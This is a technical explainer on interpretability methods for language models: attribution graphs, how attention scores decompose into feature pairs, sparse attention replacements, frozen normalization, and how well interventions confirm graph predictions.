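Freezing the attention pattern sets every change in attention weight, Δα, to zero. This keeps the linear effect of moving different content with the old weights, but removes the effect of attending to different positions.

Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts on which this deletion makes the graph essentially useless. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit, so it shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to that name. The graph reveals less here than older methods did in much smaller models, where researchers found that "induction heads" can produce such repetition by attending to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current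 token.

The other failure that Ameisen and colleagues describe in detail involves a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. In the graph, the answer comes from the token "B" and from a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". A model that attended to a random option and copied its letter could produce the same kind of graph. They manually found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features matter, but the graph didn't connect them to the choice of option.

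### Scores as sums over pairs of features

An attention score is a dot product of a query, computed from the stream at q, and a key, computed from the stream at k. Leaving out a constant scale,

S_qk = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x_q when x_k is fixed and linear in x_k when x_q is fixed. Substituting an SAE's features, bias and error for each stream and multiplying out gives

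S_qk = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms with a bias or an error

where feature i is active at the query position and feature j at the key position, the a's are their activations, and the d's are their decoder vectors. Every term in the double sum belongs to a pair of features. With a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 such terms for a single pair of positions.

The coefficient in parentheses depends only on weights, so it is the same for every prompt. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses features from a relative of the SAE, points out that computing these coefficients once for all pairs makes it efficient to calculate attention patterns afterwards. In its example, one pair interacts much more strongly than any other. The paper also splits each query and key into an average part and a token-specific part, which divides the score into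 four terms. If the average key is the same at every position, the terms that contain it add the same amount to all of a query's scores, so they don't change the softmax output.

There is no natural way to split credit for an attention score between the two features that jointly produce it. Suppose feature u has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt", feature r has an activation of 1 at "Sally", and their coefficient is 1. The score is then 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. Removing either feature reduces the score to zero, so each appears responsible for all of it, as in the earlier conjunction. Multiplying each activation by the score's derivative with respect to it also gives 2 for each feature, and the sum of 4 is twice the actual score. Assigning the 2 to the pair avoids this double counting.

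### What the softmax adds

To calculate the score's effect, suppose the head can attend only to "Sally" and one other token, whose score is 0. The softmax gives "Sally" a weight of e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. Suppose a third feature on "Sally" represents the name itself. This feature doesn't affect the score, but its contribution to a target that promotes "Sally" is 4 times the attention weight. The other token contributes nothing to the target.

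| Feature removed | Score for "Sally" | Attention weight | Target's pre-activation | Fall predicted by the frozen graph | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0.88 | 3.52 | – | – |
| name | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| u | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 1.52 |
| r | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 1.52 |
| u and r | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 1.52 |

The frozen graph correctly represents the name feature's effect but has no edge from u or r, although removing either one reduces the target's value by 43 percent. Differentiating through the softmax would reveal both effects, but it would predict a fall of only 0.84. This estimate is too small because the derivative of the attention weight with respect to the score is 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.105 at the original score and increases as the score falls. AtP\* avoids this error by recomputing attention weights exactly.

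The same pair can also have very different effects in different contexts. If the other token's score were −6, removing r would lower the weight on "Sally" only from 0.9997 to 0.9975. If the other token also had r with an activation of 1, both scores would be 2 with u and 0 without it, so removing u would leave the weight on "Sally" at 0.5. The pair contributes 2 to the score for "Sally" in all these cases, so the decomposition of the score, though exact, doesn't determine how much the pair affects the weight.

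### Assigning edges to heads

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues added this decomposition to attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). For a given head and pair of positions, they list the terms of the attention score by size and call them QK attributions. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to identify which heads to examine.

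In a transcoder graph, this second calculation is hard because an edge can span many layers. If there are three attention layers between two features, each with 12 heads, a route can pass through any of the 12 heads or stay in the residual stream at each layer. That gives 13³ = 2,197 routes, before counting the intermediate positions.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features on the residual stream after every layer, so that an edge never crosses more than one attention layer. They call this checkpointing. The part of an edge that attention carries is then a sum over the heads of a single layer:

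Σ_h a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × α_h(p_t, p_s)

The source s and target t have activations a and decoder vectors v. O_h V_h is head h's output-value matrix, and α_h is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Each term in the formula is one head's "loading" on the edge. Transcoder edges use the target's encoder vector, but this formula uses its decoder vector because an SAE's encoder only detects features and doesn't represent any step of the model's computation.

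The drawback of checkpointing is that MLP edges are no longer linear, because they are again derivatives through the original neurons. Kamath and colleagues also tried features on the attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, either of which could be combined with MLP transcoders. They rejected both because errors accumulated in the stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

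### What the case studies found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of attention heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Their attention scores combine a match for any name with a match for the names of aunts and uncles. A feature for the names of aunts and uncles is active on "Sally" because earlier heads moved information there from the first "Aunt". In those earlier heads, query-side features for first names interact with key-side features for titles that precede names.

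Kamath and colleagues then intervened on between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads, chosen for their high loadings. They reduced the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention scores, without changing the content that the heads move. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the intervention isolates the kind of effect that freezing attention patterns removes. When the researchers froze the patterns of all other heads, less than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves.

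When the model predicts "Sue" after a second "Aunt Mary" in a text that earlier contained "Aunt Mary Sue", two kinds of feature pair contribute independently to the attention score. Query-side "Mary" features interact with key-side features for the token after "Mary", and aunt-and-uncle features interact with each other. Interactions between the two groups are weak. Ranking query features and key features separately would therefore lose important information about which features interact.

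For the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the "B" information respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of this response comes from the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt, and features for a multiple-choice context strengthen this tendency. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them into A or C changed the model's answer. But the researchers could not trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

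In the most informative case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Strong edges run from features on "banana" to a feature for plausible properties in the "yellow" graph and to a feature for discordant statements in the "red" graph. The "banana" features differ somewhat between the prompts, but the differences don't explain why they activate different targets.

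Different attention heads carry the edge in the two cases, "concordance heads" for yellow and "discordance heads" for red. Pairing yellow with banana raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and pairing red with banana does the opposite. The color thus affects the answer by changing which heads attend to "banana", and a frozen graph has no edge for this influence. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads shifted their attention as predicted and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

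The same heads appear to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, features for numbers five apart interact with features for "5". Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model calculates the sum and then compares it with the stated answer. This finding is weaker than the intervention result because a missing feature or an error node could hide such a step.

Several parts of attention remain unexplained. The method lists contributions to the scores at every position, including negative ones, but a person still has to find the competing positions that mattered. With common position encodings, the query-key matrix depends on the distance between tokens, so scores may contain positional information that no feature in the stream represents. Finally, the pair contributions are in units of attention score, before the softmax, so they cannot simply be added to the graph's edges or to its influence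 scores.

### Sparse replacements for attention layers

A correct decomposition of one head can still mislead if the head does several unrelated things or shares one task with other heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to separate the tasks by training a Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) module to replace each attention layer.

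Lorsa is to attention roughly what a transcoder is to an MLP. It predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, using thousands of small heads of which only a few are active at each position. A Lorsa head reads one direction v and writes one direction w:

z_q = Σ_k α_qk (v · x_k),  output_q = z_q w

The number z_q acts as the head's activation, and its terms show which earlier tokens contributed to it. Only the K heads with the largest z contribute to the output. In each layer of Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original ones, with 64 active at a time. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 original ones, with 128 active at a time.

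About half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M derive mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. For example, two original heads contribute almost equally to a Lorsa head that repeats the word "you" when the phrase that came before it earlier appears again. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama-3.1-8B fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In automated tests, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties.

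Lorsa simplifies the information a head moves much more than its attention pattern. Reconstruction became much worse when He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, so they kept the full size and saved parameters by letting groups of Lorsa heads share one attention pattern. For Pythia, the 6,000 Lorsa heads have only 96 independent patterns per layer, so one head's attention score can include features that matter for another head's task. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) sharply reduced the number of inactive heads by initializing them from the directions that the original heads use.

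When Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors described their joint replication of attribution graphs, nobody had reproduced the attention extension on open models. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool for Qwen3-1.7B, based on work by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. The tool's graphs combine transcoders for the MLPs with Lorsa for attention, and each active Lorsa head is a node. For each such node, the tool lists the pairs of features that contribute most to its score and the largest contributions of single query or key features.

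Unlike the method of Kamath and colleagues, this design keeps the MLP edges linear. It also divides a path through several attention layers into visible steps. But it has to reconstruct every attention layer as well as every MLP, so errors can accumulate, the problem that led Kamath and colleagues to choose residual stream SAEs. Each Lorsa node also still contains a softmax and a top-K selection. An intervention can therefore change a node's attention pattern or cause a different node to be selected, and a list of score contributions doesn't predict either change.

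Two other approaches avoid long lists of pairs without replacing the attention layer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the joint space of queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts, such as one for a word's semantic category, and attributes scores to these parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a gate to every attention link and trains the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss near the original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its links as its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent as its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

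In the original models, dozens of heads may contribute to one edge between features. The retrained models have so few links left that identifying the heads responsible becomes practical. However, the resulting graph describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently even if its loss is similar.

### Frozen normalization

Removing a feature changes the length of the stream, and with it the divisor that scales every other feature. Take a stream with three perpendicular features, A, B and C, with values of 12, 4 and 3. Its length is √(144 + 16 + 9) = 13. (Real models use the length times a constant, and some first subtract the mean, which is a linear step.) Removing A reduces the length to 5:

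| Feature | Value in the stream | Normalized | A removed, divisor frozen at 13 | A removed, divisor recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| C | 3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Removing A and recomputing the divisor multiplies the normalized values of B and C by 2.6, although neither has changed in the residual stream. The frozen graph has no edge from A to a later feature that reads only B, but if that feature has a threshold of 0.5, removing A switches it on.

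An important advantage of freezing the divisor is that contributions sum to the feature's input. The feature that reads B receives 0.31, and the frozen graph attributes all of it to B. A derivative through the normalization would assign 0.28 to B, −0.26 to A and −0.02 to C. These sum to zero, as they do on every input, because scaling the whole stream doesn't change its normalized value. The derivative does show that A suppresses B, but it predicts that removing A will raise the normalized value of B by 0.26, when the true rise is 0.49.

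The error from freezing the divisor depends on the feature's share of the stream's squared length. If a feature with share f is perpendicular to the rest, removing it multiplies the normalized values of everything else by 1/√(1 − f). A's share of 85 percent is extreme. Removing a feature with a share of 1 percent would change the others by only 0.5 percent. Strong interventions can also change the divisor a lot. Setting A to −60, five times its original strength in the opposite direction, would lengthen the stream to about 60 and shrink the normalized values of B and C to about a fifth. Because everything else scales by the same factor, a frozen divisor mainly causes errors in the size of predicted effects, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect happened in their tests.

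Rescaling also affects attention and the output. If removing a feature at the query position multiplies the rest of the query by 2.6, attention scores of 1 and 0 that don't depend on that feature become 2.6 and 0, and the attention weight on the higher-scoring token rises from 0.73 to 0.93. The same factor at the final normalization would change the probabilities of two competing tokens by the same amount, without changing which one is more likely.

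The residual stream's growth from layer to layer may be a way to discard information. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that layers drown out older information by writing new information at larger magnitudes, instead of writing the negative of the old. An attribution graph that freezes the normalization divisor has no negative edge for this suppression, however strong it is.

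## How well attribution graphs predict interventions

When an experimenter changes a feature, the original model recomputes its attention patterns, its normalization divisors and every later feature. Attribution graphs leave out some of these responses and approximate others. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath therefore describe the graphs as circuit hypotheses. Researchers can check these hypotheses by intervening on the model, though some checks are much harder to pass than others.

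When attention patterns are frozen, a direct edge will almost certainly pass an intervention test, because the edge's weight and the effect of removing its source both follow from the same fixed weights.

Chains of effects are harder to confirm. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token. Ameisen and colleagues point out that inhibiting A automatically lowers B. Whether C and the token's logit also fall depends on how the model's own MLPs respond, so only these later effects test the graph.

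Even a chain that passes an intervention test may not describe the model's own mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a graph in which a "Texas" feature becomes active before the model answers "Austin". When researchers replace that feature with one for California, the model answers "Sacramento". The features belong to the transcoder, but the researchers measure the effect in the original model. The result shows that the features' directions control the answer, but not that the original model has parts corresponding to those features.

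### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to many layers, so an experimenter has to choose in which layers to change its output. Constrained patching holds the altered MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers, so only MLPs after that range can respond. Attention patterns keep their original values throughout.

The result depends on where the range ends. In the small network from the earlier sections, let a write to the stream in layer 1, let the MLP in layer 2 compute m and n, and let t read the stream in layer 3. Setting a to zero then gives:

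| Range | m | n | Fall in t |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| layers 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the longer range, m and n keep their old values, so t falls only by the weight of the direct edge from a. With the shorter range, the second MLP responds to the loss of a, so the experiment tests the chains through m and n.

Iterative patching also includes the indirect effects inside the range. After changing a, the program uses the transcoder to recompute m and n, decodes them, and continues to the next layer. At the end of the range, it puts the resulting residual stream back into the original model. With a range of layers 1 and 2, t would again fall by 6.

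However, the new values of m and n come from the transcoder. If the real MLP responded differently, iterative patching would not reveal it. Iterative patching can show what a chain of features implies for the rest of the model, but it can't confirm a step within the patched range. Errors also build up with repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues therefore validate their graphs with constrained patching. The *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues offers both methods but uses iterative patching by default, so a user who wants to test a particular step may need to change the setting.

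### Influence scores and ablations

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether their influence scores, which add up the strengths of all chains, predict the effect of ablating a feature. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn, using constrained patching over different ranges of layers, and measured the change in the output probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Of the three predictors they compared, the influence score correlated best with this change, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation.

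We would expect this order if chains matter, because an activation doesn't reflect what later layers read, and a direct edge leaves out everything that passes through other features. But the researchers compared logarithms, so a predictor could do well by getting the order of magnitude right. The divergence is also never negative, so the test can't show whether the graph was right about which token a feature promotes. The result supports using influence scores to decide which nodes to keep, but it is much weaker evidence that they predict the exact size of an effect.

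In a similar test on pairs of features, the researchers ablated each feature in a graph and recorded the change in every downstream feature as a share of its original activation. They compared the magnitude of each change with the influence score between the two features. Over 20 prompts, the average Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked the effects perfectly. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had a high score and no effect, or a low score and a large effect.

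Some of this agreement was nearly guaranteed. Each ablation covered the source's own layer and the next two, a range that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. A target inside that range could respond only through its direct connection to the source. A correlation restricted to targets after the range would better measure how well the graph predicts knock-on effects.

### Why direction survives better than size

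Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change at one token position in both the replacement model and the original, with attention frozen in both. In different runs, they changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or added a random direction. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations and compared the resulting changes in the two models.

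One layer after the intervention, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If the true change has length 1 and the predicted change has length r, the squared error is

1 + r² − 2r × cosine

Cosine similarity measures only direction, so the squared error can be very large even when the direction is fairly accurate. At a cosine of 0.8, a prediction of the correct length has a squared error of 0.4, while a prediction three times the correct length has a squared error of 5.2. Predicting no change would give a squared error of 1.

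Both measures got worse over later layers. Predictions of direction worsened gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on size as potentially "catastrophic", especially with larger transcoders. They suspect the cause is the frozen normalization divisors, which mainly distort the size of an effect. These errors multiply from layer to layer, so if each layer made the predicted change 20 percent too large, it would be about six times the correct size after ten layers. The constant error terms may also contribute, as they did in Li's test of predicted outputs.

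Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error than cross-layer transcoders one layer after the intervention, but errors accumulated slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the shorter paths of cross-layer transcoders help limit this accumulation.

Most interventions in the case studies worked as expected, which seems at odds with these results, but the case studies usually changed a whole group of similar features and checked only whether other groups rose or fell. For example, when the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the "basketball" logit but had much less effect on the features on the other path. This confirms that the paths are largely separate, but a prediction with the wrong size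 could still pass the test.

### The same test in image generators

*DifFRACT* repeats the test between pairs of features in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. The researchers built 86 graphs, each explaining one feature, and took the 30 most influential features from each. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the original model's MLP output at one position and measured the change in the pre-activations of the other 29. They dropped pairs in which both the predicted and actual effects were zero, such as those where the target comes before the source. Keeping these pairs would have made the graphs look more accurate than they are.

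The rest of the model ran with nothing frozen, unlike in the experiments of Ameisen and colleagues, so an ablation could also act through attention and normalization. The researchers later ran the test on two other image generators.

| Model | Kind of feature explained | Graphs | Median Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | image | 51 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | text | 35 | 0.56 |
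| FLUX.1[dev] | image | 80 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium | image | 80 | 0.57 |

Individual graphs for FLUX.1[schnell] ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The median for image features is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found, even though nothing was frozen. The test covers only the most influential features, and the graphs come from the paper's own case studies, not a random sample.

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation was higher, with medians of 0.78 for image features and 0.76 for text features. This correlation depends mostly on the few pairs with very large effects, which the graphs predicted well. Among pairs with low or medium scores, those with the same predicted influence could have effects that differed tenfold or more. The strongest connections are therefore more reliable than the ranking of the weaker ones.

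On 30 targets, increasing the number of backward passes from 500 to 1,500 doubled the size of the pruned graph but raised the average Spearman correlation only from 0.658 to 0.691. This suggests that most of the mismatch comes from the method's approximations rather than from leaving out weak features.

*DifFRACT* also tests whether a graph is useful for choosing interventions. Image generators often ignore unusual colors in a prompt, for example by drawing a red stop sign when the prompt is "a white stop sign". The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three. They generated 240 images per method from eight prompts.

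| How they chose the three other features | Images with the requested color | Images with the object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Features chosen from the graph produced the right color more often than those chosen by co-activation, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects. The graph's color advantage was larger on FLUX.1[dev], where its features produced the requested color in 81.9 percent of images that were red without intervention, compared with 62.7 percent for co-activation. Because the researchers set every feature to −80 times its activation, this experiment shows that the graph can identify relevant features but provides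 almost no evidence about its edge weights.

### Groups of features in language models

Friedman and Song provide a newer test on a language model, Gemma-2-2B. They first edited facts in the model's weights and recorded which features appeared in or disappeared from its attribution graph. They then used constrained patching on the unedited model, either to promote the new answer by strengthening the features that had appeared, or to suppress the old answer by inhibiting those that had disappeared.

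Editing a single feature rarely changed the answer's logit much, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found, because several features share a concept. Editing groups of features had large effects. Over 24 edits, strengthening the top 5 percent of the selected features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average logit, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence score. The two methods were about equally effective at suppressing the old answer (−42.4 and −41.3).

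The selected features also outperformed equally large groups chosen by activation or at random. Features chosen by influence score suppressed answers about as well as the selected features did, so influence scores also contain information that activations lack. The scores were less useful for finding features that promote the new answer, even though Friedman and Song calculated them for that answer.

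Yang and colleagues replaced features for Mars with features for Earth in a model that reads images. The later features and the answer changed to concepts related to Earth. This intervention tests the intermediate steps as well as the answer, but it is a single example and does not measure how accurately the graph predicted the changes.

### Pushing features below zero

A feature with a ReLU or JumpReLU never activates negatively in normal use, but Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the model's answer changed. Their standard intervention multiplies an activation by −1, which subtracts twice the feature's contribution. When they added features that were inactive on a prompt, they often used values well above those features' typical activations.

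They suspect that this is necessary because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism. In the acronym graph from the first section, the group that promotes words starting with "D" has six features, while the group for "A" in second position has one. Multiplying that feature by −1 had little effect on the "DAG" logit, but multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. If other features or error nodes carry the same information, removing one feature leaves much of it in place. Constrained patching also doesn't change the feature's contributions after the chosen range. A larger change can make up for these omissions.

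But it also makes the result harder to compare with the graph. In the small network, setting a to −2 instead of 0 has these effects:

| Route from a to t | First-order estimate of the fall | Actual fall at a = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 2 | 2 |
| through m | 8 | 2 |
| through n | 0 | 9 |
| all routes | 10 | 13 |

The feature m is already at zero when a reaches 1, so lowering a further has no more effect through m. But n, which the graph doesn't show, keeps growing and soon accounts for most of the drop in t. An experimenter who saw only the large drop might mistake it for confirmation of the edges through m.

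Setting a feature to zero can be a stronger intervention than it appears. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* measures interventions on a scale defined by two matched prompts, one true statement and one false. A dose of 1 leaves a neuron at its original value, −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt, and 0 puts it halfway between the two. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The halfway point is 3, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3, well past the −1 that would swap in the other prompt's value. If its activation on the false statement were 0, the same ablation would be a dose of −1. Zeroing two features may therefore remove very different amounts of the information that distinguishes the prompts.

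### Self-repair

Ablation can also have a smaller effect than expected because other parts of the model compensate. *The Hydra Effect* found this self-repair even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and would be an obvious cause of self-repair.

Normalization causes some self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined the tokens on which an attention head had the largest direct effects. Setting the head's output to zero reduced the normalization scale on all of these tokens, and replacing the output with its average reduced the scale on 98.75 percent of them. A smaller scale enlarges the effect of everything that remains. Self-repair was also so noisy that dividing it by the head's direct effect often gave extreme, meaningless values. A single average correction for all ablations would therefore be unreliable.

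*Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers a simpler explanation for much of the compensation. It studied how four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the dose given to these core neurons and measured how much other units, such as later neurons, contributed to the verdict. Between a dose of 1 and a dose of −1, a unit's contribution was close to a straight line:

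contribution = own part + γ × dose

A unit with a negative γ, called a counterweight, opposes the core neurons. When an ablation weakens the core neurons' signal, the counterweight's opposition weakens too. This looks like repair, but no backup has switched on, because the counterweight was already opposing the core neurons before the ablation.

Of 81 units that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance in contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation the researchers checked. The high share of counterweights may not be typical, because the researchers picked units that clearly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

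If sparse features behave the same way, a counterweight that is active on the original prompt can appear in an attribution graph with a negative edge to the output, and a linear edge can predict how its opposition weakens. The prediction would fail for strong interventions, because the responses leveled off beyond a dose of −1. It would also fail for backups that are inactive until something else is removed.

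Influence scores lose this advantage because they ignore signs. Suppose a source adds 5 to a logit directly and also activates a second feature that subtracts 2. Removing the source lowers the logit by 3, but the score adds the path through the second feature to the source's influence instead of subtracting it. Self-repair can therefore make a high-scoring feature look unimportant in an ablation, even when every edge in the graph is correct.

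### Choosing the range with the largest effect

In the same example, the result of constrained patching depends on which layers are patched. If the range ends before the counterweight's layer, the counterweight responds and the logit falls by 3. If the range includes that layer, the counterweight's output is fixed and the logit falls by 5. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which here would be the range that blocks self-repair.

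The rule also makes a graph's predictions more likely to be confirmed, because with many ranges to choose from, even an unimportant feature may move the output in the expected direction in one of them. A large effect in the best range shows that the feature can influence the output, but doesn't measure the feature's total effect in the unmodified model.

Experimenters can correct for this by giving the comparison features the same advantage. Friedman and Song chose the best strength and range separately for every group, including the random ones. This probably makes all their effects too large, but the differences between groups remain informative. Experimenters can also fix the range in advance, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they compared pairs of features.

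The graph can also predict how the effect varies with the range. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act on the "DAG" logit mainly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of inhibiting the "Analytics" features to level off as the end of the range approached layer 13, and to shrink as the range covered more of the later features. Comparing the whole curve is a stricter test than reporting its highest point, because a graph that placed the intermediate features in the wrong layers would predict a different curve even if it correctly predicted that inhibiting "Analytics" lowers the logit.
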